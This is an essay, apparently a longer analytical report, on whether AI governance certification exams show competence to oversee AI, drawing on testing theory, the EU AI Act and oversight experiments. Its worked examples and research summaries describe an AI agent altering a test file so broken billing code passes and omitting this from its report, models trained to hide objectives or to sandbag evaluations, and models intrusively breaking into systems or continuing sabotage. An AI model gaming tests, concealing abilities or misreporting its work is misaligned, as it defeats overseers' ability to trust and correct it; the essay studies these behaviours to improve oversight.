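# Can a certification exam show that someone is competent to oversee AI systems?

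## The exams and the claim that rests on them

AI oversight means checking an AI system's behaviour, and the evidence about that behaviour, with the power to object, correct the system or stop it. People do this in different jobs. Some decide whether the results of an evaluation, a test of what a system can do or how it behaves, justify releasing the system. Some watch a running system for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Others audit systems that a bank or a hospital already uses. Since 2024 professional bodies have sold multiple-choice exams in AI governance and AI audit to people who do this work or want to. Employers and regulators therefore need to know whether a pass is good evidence that the holder can do the work.

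Demand for people to oversee AI systems has grown, but there is no settled way to recognise who is competent to do it. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not name an exam or diploma that would prove someone qualifies. IAPP, a professional body that began in data privacy, describes the effect of a similar duty in *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*: demand for privacy staff grew exponentially once regulators began to require organisations to designate qualified people. In IAPP's survey of AI governance, the *AI Governance Profession Report infographic* (2025), 98% expected to need more staff for this work, with organisations estimating an average of 9.8 more people over the next twelve months. Only 8% were recruiting, which suggests that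 most meant to give the work to existing staff. Almost a quarter said that finding qualified AI professionals was a significant challenge.

For an employer in that position, an exam pass is the easiest proof to get. An employee can earn one in a few weeks for less than a thousand dollars, and anyone can verify it in a minute. Watching the same person review a real evaluation takes far longer and requires a second person who already knows how to review one well.

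### Certification, licence and training certificate

A licence is a permission that the law requires for some jobs, such as doctor or lawyer. A certification is a voluntary credential from a professional body. A training certificate comes at the end of a course. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence describes a certificate programme as one that teaches, tests whether participants have learned what the course set out to teach, and gives the certificate only to those who pass. IAPP's AI exam leads to a certification. IAPP also sells courses, but according to its *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024), nobody has to take the course, and separate groups of experts developed the training and the exam.

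In practice, the distinction between a licence and a certification is less firm. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) point out in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that schoolteachers need a "certification" that works as a licence. Raymond, in *Job Analysis, Practice Analysis, and the Content of Credentialing Examinations*, gives the example of radiologic technologists, who take a voluntary test that some states require for a licence. Margolis and colleagues also note that once a company makes a certification a condition of employment, the credential could be seen as mandatory. Something similar would happen if companies began to offer a certified employee as proof of competent oversight.

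The type of credential also affects how far to trust the body behind it. A licence normally comes from a public agency, which is meant to be impartial between the candidate and the public. A private organisation can set up a certification far more easily, and Margolis and colleagues write that when several providers compete, independence is harder to secure and conflicts of interest are harder to contain. A certifying body earns fees from the people it tests, which is a reason to read its claims about its own credentials with some care, though it does not make any particular exam a poor one.

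### AIGP and AAIA

IAPP opened the exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification in April 2024. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions. Under the 2024 handbook, 85 of them counted towards the score and 15 did not, about 30% were based on case studies, and each question had one correct answer among four options. The sample questions in IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) now include one that asks for three correct options out of five, with no credit for getting only two. The guide and the handbook list the exam as three hours long, and IAPP's *AIGP Exam*, the page in its online shop, lists 2.75 hours plus a 15-minute break. Members pay $649 and others $799, the same as at the launch. Candidates sit the exam at a test centre or at home under remote supervision.

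The handbook states that the credential has no prerequisites, and the 2026 guide lists only fees and continuing education as requirements. IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study but says some people will need fewer. In principle, someone who has never worked with an AI system can prepare for the exam in a working week. Professional credentials more typically combine education, experience and an exam, according to Margolis and colleagues, although many certifications require neither education nor experience.

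ISACA, an association for people who work in information-systems audit, security and risk, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certification. According to ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide*, candidates have 150 minutes for 90 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The exam costs $459 for members and $599 for non-members, and those who pass pay another $50 to apply for the certification. ISACA converts the number of correct answers to a scale from 200 to 800 and passes everyone who reaches 450. Here too, candidates can take the exam at a test centre or under supervision at home.

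AAIA candidates must already hold an audit credential. The 2025 guide accepts three: ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), the Certified Internal Auditor and the American Certified Public Accountant. ISACA has since added six credentials, announced in *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*. The current rules, in *How to get AAIA certified*, admit every active CISA holder, as well as internal auditors and accountants from several countries if their role centres on IT audit or IT advice.

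The two credentials have different entry rules, so they give employers different evidence. An AAIA holder has qualified as an auditor or accountant and has also passed an exam about AI. If the holder audits AI systems well, the earlier training and practice may be the main reason. The AIGP doesn't guarantee any such background, so an employer who knows nothing else about a holder has only the exam result to go on.

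*AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA also certifies people in AI security management and AI risk, and that it plans to launch an AI governance certification, now in beta, in early 2027.

### Two claims about what a pass shows

Both bodies make a weak claim, that holders of their credentials know the basics, and a strong claim, that holders can do the job. Sometimes both claims appear in the same document.

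In its 2026 study guide, IAPP ties the AIGP to "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", then a few pages later credits holders with "the ability to deploy AI in a manner that abates risk". When it launched the exam, IAPP (2024) went further, stating that anyone who holds the credential "can ensure safety and trust" as organisations build, release and run AI systems. In the handbook, IAPP describes the exam as a way to determine professional competence and experience. The claim about experience is odd, since the exam admits people with none and multiple-choice answers don't record what anyone has done.

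ISACA also makes both a smaller and a larger claim in the same guide. It says its pass mark of 450 represents "the minimum standard of knowledge", but at the back it tells readers that certification "proves to employers that you have what it takes" to add value. The larger claim, however, is about ISACA's certifications in general, which it describes as combining an exam with credit for work and education.

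Employers need the stronger claim to be true, even though it could be dismissed as advertising. A company that wants someone to recognise a faulty system and stop it has little use for a fundamental understanding that the person never applies to the system.

### Validity belongs to a reading of the scores

Testing specialists discuss the gap between these claims as a question of validity. The main American guidelines on testing are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes them jointly with two other bodies, the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). In its first chapter, the 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. It describes the phrase "the validity of the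 test" as incorrect when used without further qualification. A committee is now revising that edition, and AERA and NCME have invited their members to comment on the proposed changes, including those on workplace testing and credentialing.

On this definition, the AIGP could be a valid measure of basic knowledge without being a valid measure of the ability to oversee a system. Even good evidence that it measures basic knowledge would not show that it measures the ability to oversee.

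The same chapter describes two ways to misinterpret exam scores. First, the exam may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure. An oversight exam would have this fault if it covered monitoring policies but never required candidates to notice an anomaly. Testing specialists call this construct underrepresentation, a construct being the characteristic a test is meant to measure. Second, the exam may also measure something irrelevant, such as a knack for eliminating implausible answers, which raises scores but has nothing to do with AI. Specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance.

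*Validity* also requires a test's developer to support the interpretations it intends, and a user who reads anything more into the scores to supply evidence for the addition. So an employer who decides independently that an AIGP holder can detect misaligned behaviour must show that this is true. If the certifying body has advertised that holders can do the job, the body must supply the evidence.

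Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned this way of thinking into a procedure. One writes out the argument that leads from a candidate's answers to the decision about the candidate, and then examines each inference in it. Margolis and colleagues set out four inferences. Suppose a candidate answers 70 of 85 scored questions correctly. The scoring inference is that 70 fairly reflects how she did, under standard conditions and with sound marking. The generalisation inference is that she would do about as well on a different selection of questions from the same blueprint, the published list of topics with the number of questions for each. The extrapolation inference goes from her performance on the exam to her performance on the tasks of the job. The last inference, use, goes from her result to a decision, such as the body certifying her or a company putting her in charge of a system.

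Testing organisations have well-understood methods for the first two inferences. Extrapolation and use are much harder to support, and Margolis and colleagues add that the more ambitious the claim, the harder it is to support, because every inference has to hold. They also urge caution about extrapolation because someone who knows the right thing to do in the artificial setting of a multiple-choice test may not do it in practice.

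### What the testing profession promises

Specialists have generally responded by claiming less for the exams. Susan Case, then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, wrote in a 2009 column for The Bar Examiner that a credentialing exam establishes whether candidates have mastered the essential knowledge and skills of a field at the time they sit it. She was answering a concern that research on the American bar exam had not focused on how well scores predict success as a lawyer. She said the exam was never meant to predict that, and that a pass does not guarantee success in practice. One of her reasons was that no fair, measurable standard of success would fit lawyers in every setting. She also observed that a lawyer who knows the law can still perform badly because of disorganisation, alcohol or dishonesty.

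Margolis and colleagues likewise write that scores from credentialing exams are not designed to predict success on the job or to distinguish among applicants who have met the minimum. In *Questions About Testing in Certification and Licensure Settings*, the Association of Test Publishers answers "No" to the question of whether an employer can use a credentialing test as an employment test. It explains that employment tests are meant to rank applicants, while credentialing tests are meant to establish a minimum or proficient level, so the two are designed quite differently.

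Even the modest claim assumes some connection between the exam and conduct at work. Licensing exams exist to protect the public, and they can do that only if the people who pass do less harm at work than the people who fail would have done. Case herself holds that a lack of competence puts clients at risk. The profession does not promise that the connection is strong, or that it will hold for a particular person.

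### Seven premises

The associations behind the *Standards* recommend breaking any interpretation of scores into the propositions it depends on. Their example in *Validity* is a mathematics test that decides who is ready for an advanced course. Its users need evidence that the course really does require certain skills, that the test covers them, that there is a sound way to assess success in the course, and that high scorers do better there than low scorers. The inference from "passed the exam" to "competent to oversee AI systems", together with the decision to rely on it, comes apart in a similar way:

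Premise 1: It is possible to state the job, meaning what an AI overseer does and what knowledge, skill and judgement the work takes.

Premise 2 is that an observer with enough time and access could recognise good performance, and so tell a competent overseer from a poor one.

Premise 3: The exam's content covers the job, including the parts that do not lend themselves to exam questions.

Premise 4 is that choosing among printed answers takes the same skill as finding a fault that nobody has pointed out.

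Premise 5: The pass mark separates the able from the rest, with tolerably few mistakes in either direction.

Premise 6: Scores track work, in that people who do better on the exam also do better oversight.

Premise 7 is that hiring or assigning people because they hold the credential gives an organisation better checks on its AI systems than it would otherwise have had.

The weak claim is that a holder probably knows the basics. It needs only reduced forms of premises 3 and 5, that the questions fairly sample the basics and that the pass mark is set where experts would expect someone with basic knowledge to score. A careful exam programme can support both from its own records. The strong claim depends on the first six premises, and an employer or regulator who relies on the credential needs the seventh as well.

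Premise 2 matters largely because of premise 6, since nobody can check scores against performance at work without a measure of that performance (a criterion). Strong direct evidence for premise 6 would in turn make the argument depend less on premises 3 and 4. The associations accept in *Validity* that a test can predict performance without sampling the content of the job, and an exam might sort overseers fairly well simply because diligent people both study hard and check carefully. Premise 7 can fail even if all the others hold. A company might appoint an excellent certified overseer but give her no power to stop anything, or might drop its other checks once it has her.

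Without direct evidence for premise 6, the case depends on the rest of the argument, and each added premise makes the conclusion less certain. Someone who gives each of the seven premises a 90% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all seven are true at about 48% (0.9^7). This estimate is crude because the premises are probably related, since a field that can describe its work well will probably also write better exams, and because most of them are matters of degree. Still, a person could find every premise reasonable and be wrong to feel confident about the conclusion.

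The field is still working on premise 1, which looks like the easiest to grant. On 30 September 2026, almost two and a half years after the AIGP exam opened, IAPP published a framework to define and standardise the roles and skills of AI governance. Ashley Casovan, who directs its AI Governance Center, introduces the research by asking who these professionals are and what types of work they do (Casovan, in *AI Governance Skills Framework*). The exam was originally based on a list of required knowledge and skills that IAPP drew up with an advisory board, but such a list does not specify which tasks an overseer has to carry out, or how well.

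## What a competent overseer must be able to do

We need to define the job of overseeing AI before we can judge whether an exam covers it. A useful description would let two people watch an overseer at work and agree on whether she was doing the job. It would also separate her own abilities from what her employer provides, since an exam can only measure her abilities.

### Competence, and what the employer supplies

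Competence in oversight has four parts. Knowledge is what the overseer understands, such as why a small test gives little evidence about rare failures. Skill is what she can do, such as finding the important entry in a long log. Judgement is deciding well when no rule settles the matter, such as whether an odd result justifies delaying a release. The last part is the disposition to look for faults unprompted and to object even when her colleagues would rather she didn't.

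A competent overseer must be in the habit of looking for faults as well as able to find them, though people often describe competence only as ability. That omission is serious for oversight because an AI system's output usually looks fine and is fine, so the work rarely prompts anyone to look harder. An overseer who could find a fault if told it was there, but who doesn't look, lets it through just as an ignorant overseer would.

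An overseer's authority, time and access come from her employer. She has authority if her objections have an effect, and access if she can see the logs, the test data and the system itself. A rough test of whether something is part of her competence is whether she would keep it if she moved to another company. She would lose her login, her power to halt a release and the hours her manager set aside for the work, but she would keep her knowledge, skill and judgement. She would also keep much of her disposition, although almost anyone can learn to stop objecting in a workplace that punishes it.

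Noticing a fault and being able to act on it are easy to confuse. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that oversight relies on a person with enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to understand when something might be off. But an overseer needs authority to act on a fault, not to notice it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) instead lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system, epistemic access (the information and understanding needed for an informed decision), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power comes mostly from the employer. Epistemic access depends on both the employer, who supplies the records, and the overseer, who must be able to read them. Self-control and fitting intentions are close to what the disposition to act requires. The paper finds little in the EU AI Act that corresponds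 to intentions, because the Act concerns people's actions rather than their motives.

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, sets out the employer's share in more detail. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Someone who doubts an evaluation may need computing power to run it again, and an exam can't show whether she will have it.

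### What the EU AI Act asks

The AI Act is the obvious place to look for an official statement of the job. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them in their work, and it places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14, as the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces it, lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do:

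- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

This list places a duty on the provider rather than setting qualifications for the overseer. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee in these ways, "as appropriate and proportionate". A company could comply by building clear displays and a working stop button, and the article would still leave open how competent the overseer has to be.

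The second item also requires less than it may seem to. A reviewer can remain aware of automation bias and explain it accurately to an examiner, yet still approve every recommendation on her screen. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of checklist items that an auditor could take almost directly from the article: the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. According to the paper, such a checklist may do little to reduce risk, and the alternative is to test whether the oversight works.

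The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of these, an exam might measure only competence, since training can be checked from records, and authority and support depend on the employer. The article doesn't define "necessary", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. But the overseer's judgement matters a good deal, because a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

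IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when teams are asked to document this oversight, they point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart might show who has authority, but it isn't evidence that they are competent.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act requires more overseers but does not raise the standard of skill. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

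Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely, to staff and others who operate or use AI systems on an organisation's behalf. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient" level of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Organisations now have to take measures that support the development of literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

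Even the stricter version did not require an exam. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reported that the Commission required no training certificate. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, told organisations that Article 4 did not oblige them to measure their employees' knowledge.

As of December 2026, none of the Act's provisions on literacy or oversight specifies an exam, a diploma or a level of skill. Only one of the three articles, the amended Article 4, already applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows that Articles 14 and 26 begin to apply on 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly,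 but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some regulated products where other law protects people equally well. This power does not cover Article 26, so the requirement for competent people would remain.

The Commission's guidelines or a European technical standard could later say in more detail what a competent overseer must be able to do. The amended Act includes Articles 14 and 26 among the subjects of the guidelines. European standards bodies are also writing technical standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by then. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) refers to another, still in draft, that covers logging,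 transparency and human oversight.

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) proposes three tiers of literacy and reserves the top one for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. These people should be able to monitor the system, recognise malfunction and drift (a gradual change in performance), detect bias, know when and how to override the system, and tell high-risk uses from prohibited ones. The paper recommends that employers document an assessment of each overseer's competence at least once a year and whenever the system changes. It advises against certifying AI literacy for now, because nobody has a validated way to measure it and a certificate would lend "the look of rigour to untested courses".

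That description of the job is better than the Act's. Still, "recognise malfunction" names a result without specifying what a malfunction looks like or where the overseer would find it. Article 14 of the Act also covers only oversight of systems in use, which leaves out the people who decide whether to release them. A more exact description has to start from particular tasks.

### Judging an evaluation

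Suppose a company wants to release a customer-service model that must never reveal one customer's data to another. Its evaluation team tries 50 times to extract such data, and the model refuses every time. The team reports a failure rate of 0% and concludes that the model is safe. The overseer has to judge whether the result supports releasing it.

She needs to know how little 50 trials can show. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^50. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 60%, so a model that leaks data once in every hundred attempts would more often than not produce exactly this report. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

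(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

She can get nearly the same answer, 6%, in her head by dividing 3 by the number of trials. At the usual level of confidence, the test hasn't ruled out a success rate of one attempt in 17. The team would need 299 trials without a successful attempt to bring the bound below 1%.

Even 6% is too low if the trials were not independent. The team may have written ten prompts and run each five times. If the five runs of a prompt always give the same result, the team has in effect done ten trials, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

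The calculation also depends on the model behaving in the test as it will with customers. Two common reasons to doubt this are contamination, where the test prompts or close copies of them may have been in the training data, and test awareness, where the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. More trials of the same kind would shrink the bound but fix neither problem. The overseer should therefore ask where the prompts came from, whether anyone checked them against the training data, and whether the team looked for signs that the model had detected the test.

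Most of what she has to notice is missing from the report. It gives no upper bound alongside the 0%, and perhaps nothing about where the prompts came from. She then has to decide what to do, and she can't do that from statistics alone. A failure rate of up to 6% might be acceptable for a model whose drafts an employee reads before sending, but it is hard to accept for one that talks directly to thousands of customers and can see their accounts. She could refuse the release, ask for 300 new trials with fresh prompts, or approve the model without access to customer records.

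### Spotting misaligned behaviour

A software company asks an AI agent to fix a fault in its billing program. After an hour, the agent correctly reports that all the tests now pass. The log shows that two attempted repairs failed the same test. The agent then changed the expected amount in the test file to match the program's wrong answer, which left the customers' bills still wrong.

The agent has pursued passing tests instead of a working program, which fits the definition of misaligned behaviour. To recognise this, the overseer must understand that a test is evidence about a program only if whoever repairs the program leaves the test unchanged. She must also be able to read a record of code changes. An overseer without programming experience could understand the principle and still not recognise the edit to the test on her screen.

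The edit may be one line among several hundred that nobody has marked as suspicious, and the agent may leave it out of its closing summary. She has to think of checking whether the agent changed the tests, ideally out of habit, because here the result looks perfect.

Changing a test is sometimes legitimate. The company may have changed its prices, making the old expected amount out of date, or someone may have told the agent to update the tests. The overseer has to check the instructions and work out the correct amount. If the edit was wrong, she should reject the repair, restore the test and run it again. She also has to decide how far back to look, because the agent may have done the same thing in work that the company accepted last month. She can do all of this without settling whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

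### Auditing a deployment

A bank uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant loans. According to the bank's documents, a trained employee reviews each recommendation, looks at the applicant's file and makes the final decision. An auditor obtains the system's records and finds that one reviewer's account has approved a recommendation every four seconds, hour after hour.

The auditor must know roughly what a real review involves. If a loan file takes several minutes to read, a reviewer cannot have read it in four seconds. She must also know what the timestamps record, because they could mislead her. A reviewer might read 50 files in the morning and then enter all the approvals together. Or thirty reviewers might share one login, which would give each of them two minutes per file. Sharing a login would be a different problem, because the bank could not tell who had approved each file.

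The description of the review process may be excellent, and a lender would expect a log full of approvals, so neither looks alarming by itself. The auditor finds the fault by comparing the two, which means she has to ask for the log. She would also want to know how often the reviewer had disagreed with the system. Once Article 26 applies, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which should make these logs easier to get.

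If no innocent explanation holds up, the auditor must decide what to report and how strongly. Reporting that reviewers would benefit from more training would be comfortable but probably wrong, because reviewers with four seconds per file lack time, which only the bank can give them. She may have to tell the bank that the human review described in its documents does not exist, recommend that it stop relying on the system until that review is in place, and ask it to re-examine past decisions.

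### One occupation or several

These tasks are specific enough to teach and observe, and experiments can measure how well people do them. But they come from three different jobs, and one could reasonably object that "AI oversight" is a label for several occupations. A clinician who oversees a diagnostic system has to recognise an implausible diagnosis. A compliance officer at a bank has to know lending law and how the bank keeps its records. A safety evaluator at an AI developer needs statistics and experience with models. If the three swapped jobs, each would probably do badly for lack of competence, even with all the authority, time and access they wanted.

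The official rules partly support the objection. The European Commission's report on the code of practice describes four responsibilities that a developer of general-purpose models must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Even within a single company, "oversight" is only one of the four. Velasco and colleagues put all overseers of high-risk systems in one tier, but they still call for "deep system-specific competence" in that tier.

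Defenders of a common credential can reply that the occupations share a core. In all three tasks, someone gives the overseer a reassuring summary, and she has to check it against the underlying record. She has to know what that record would look like if the summary were false, consider innocent explanations, and report the problem if none of them fits, even if the report is unwelcome. The clinician does much the same when a confident diagnosis doesn't match the patient. The core also includes some teachable knowledge, such as automation bias and the limits of small tests. Article 14 rests on a similar assumption, since it gives one list of abilities for systems as different as those used in hiring and in biometric identification.

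I think the reply is correct but incomplete, because tasks that fit the same description can require different skills. Proofreaders and programmers both look for mistakes that someone else has overlooked, but nobody would hire one to do the other's work for that reason. Someone who has the core without the specialist knowledge might realise that she should check the agent's log but be unable to understand it.

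The first premise holds well for a particular job in a particular setting, where people who know the work can write down tasks like these three. For AI oversight in general, it holds only for the core tasks that different oversight jobs share. We can't identify those tasks from a definition of oversight. That would require a job analysis that studied clinicians, compliance officers and evaluators separately and then compared what they do.

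## How good oversight can be recognised and measured

The customer-data test, the altered billing test and the four-second loan reviews are easy to mark because, unlike real work, they come with the right answers. To learn whether people with higher exam scores oversee AI systems better, researchers need a measure of performance at work, called a criterion. The second premise is that an observer with enough time and access could obtain this measure.

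The natural way to measure an overseer's performance is to count how many of the faults in the cases she reviews she catches, and how often she objects when nothing is wrong. Both counts require someone to know, from a source other than the overseer, which cases were faulty.

### Why ordinary work gives a poor criterion

Serious failures can be extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, searched its records for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems during a security test. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude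 then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Four failures are far too few to grade anyone on. The January incident also went unnoticed for months, so anyone reviewing performance that spring would have found nothing wrong. Even the total of four depends on the search, whose first pass set aside more than 470 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Those could include a serious failure that left no sign of internet access.

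Testers also rarely find some kinds of misaligned behaviour, even when they look for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found no case in which a model sabotaged research without prompting. When it gave models a sabotage attempt already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Other faults are fairly common but take a long time to notice. A loan system that treats one group of applicants unfairly may look normal until someone compares a year of decisions.

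Employers have other measures, such as a manager's rating or the number of incidents under an overseer's supervision. A year without incidents could mean that she is good at the job, that the system was sound, or that nobody has found the failures yet. A manager sees her objections but not the faults she let through. Companies also tend to investigate the cases she flags rather than the ones she approves, so they are more likely to discover her false alarms than her misses. As a result, an overseer who rarely objects can end up with a better record than one who objects more often.

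A second expert could recheck a random sample of approved cases. This is a fairer measure, but it requires many rechecks when faults are rare. If one case in a thousand is bad, a sample of a thousand approved cases will contain about one miss even if the overseer catches nothing. The second expert may miss it too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new, with poorly understood effects and limits, so nobody can assume that the more senior reviewer is right.

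For these reasons, researchers mostly measure oversight with cases whose answers they already know, because they either planted the fault or confirmed it by other means.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Once it is known which cases are bad, each of an overseer's decisions falls into one of four groups. A hit is a bad case that she flags, and a miss is a bad case that she passes. A false alarm is a good case that she flags, and a correct pass is a good case that she passes. Suppose two overseers review the same 200 cases, 20 of them bad.

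| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 bad cases) | 16 | 10 |
| Misses | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms (of 180 good cases) | 36 | 4 |
| Correct passes | 144 | 176 |
| Share of all decisions correct | 80% | 93% |
| Sensitivity | about 1.7 | about 2.0 |

The share of correct decisions is the most familiar measure, but it is the least useful one here. Someone who flagged nothing, without reviewing any cases, would be right in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%, and would score higher than A.

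Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators, separates two things that this percentage mixes together. In the theory, every case strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Bad cases seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. She flags whatever exceeds some level of suspicion, which is her threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, it can be worked out from her hit rate H and her false-alarm rate F:

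sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. For A, z(0.80) − z(0.20) = 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. For B, z(0.50) − z(0.022) = 0 + 2.01, or about 2.0. (Doctors use the word "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which would put A ahead by 80% to 50%.)

B is better at telling bad cases from good ones, but she misses half of the bad ones. Her threshold is high, so she objects only when a case looks very suspicious. Whether she is the better overseer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A makes 32 more false alarms than B and six fewer misses, so A does less damage if a miss is more than about 5.3 times as harmful as a false alarm (32 ÷ 6). A missed data leak could easily do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary check. But a false alarm that shuts down a hospital's system for a day does far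 more harm than an unnecessary check, and B could be the better overseer there.

An employer can also change a threshold far more easily than sensitivity. If B flagged as many good cases as A does, the theory predicts that she would catch about 18 of the 20 bad ones, two more than A. Telling her that the company would rather investigate 36 false alarms than miss a leak might be enough to change her threshold. A test that reports only a hit rate would lead the company to pass her over for a habit it could quickly correct.

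The rarity of faults also affects the threshold. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a particular kind of object in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The search task is much simpler than reading an AI agent's log, but the result gives reason to expect that an overseer will miss a larger share of faults at work, where they are scarce, than in a test where one case in ten is bad.

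The difference between A's and B's sensitivity could also be due to chance, and the two could be equally good. The difference is about 0.3, but with only 20 bad cases its standard error is about 0.5 if the two estimates are independent. It would take roughly nine times as many cases, about 1,800 with 180 bad ones among them, for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error.

### Auditing games

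Auditing games are the experiments closest to the work of a safety evaluator. A red team prepares an AI model with a known fault, and a blue team investigates the model without being told what the fault is. The organisers know the fault, so they can mark the blue team's findings.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known early game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises it, the red team trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. The blue teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal workings and analyse its training data. Several teams identified the objective, but their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

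That outcome supports premise 2, since skilled people found a deliberately hidden fault and others could confirm that they were right. It is less useful for ranking the auditors. Only one team went without the data, so we can't tell whether its members were weaker auditors or were just as good but lacked the data they needed.

A harder game followed in December 2025, when *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities during an evaluation. The red team prepared five models, two that deliberately underperformed on at least one task and three that were benign. It could also give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to provoke false alarms. The blue team of three or four auditors had to state how confident they were that each model was sandbagging.

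The rules for winning cover both halves of the criterion. The blue team had to assign at least 90% confidence of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to any benign one. It also had to support each accusation with evidence the referee could follow, scoring at least four out of seven for clarity. An auditor would therefore lose by accusing every model, or by guessing correctly without being able to explain why.

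In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, so it classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could also train them on a few correct answers, which tends to bring out concealed abilities. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

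These specialists had weeks of working time between them, so the result is sobering for anyone who hopes that a competent person will simply notice a fault. But the score of one in five also depends a great deal on how hard the red team makes the task, so it should not be read as a measure of their competence. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the same methods mostly worked and missed one sandbagging model. A red team that can train a fault directly into a model may also produce faults that are harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The game can show that a task is hard, but it cannot measure how much better one auditor is than another.

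### People who check an AI's advice

Far more research exists on an easier situation, in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. The clinician and the loan reviewer do this kind of oversight. Experiments can give each participant dozens of cases and so measure individual performance, which auditing games have not done.

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the system did not point it out. The reviewer who approves a bad loan because the system recommended it makes a commission error, and the overseer who never looks for the edited test file makes an omission error.

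In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

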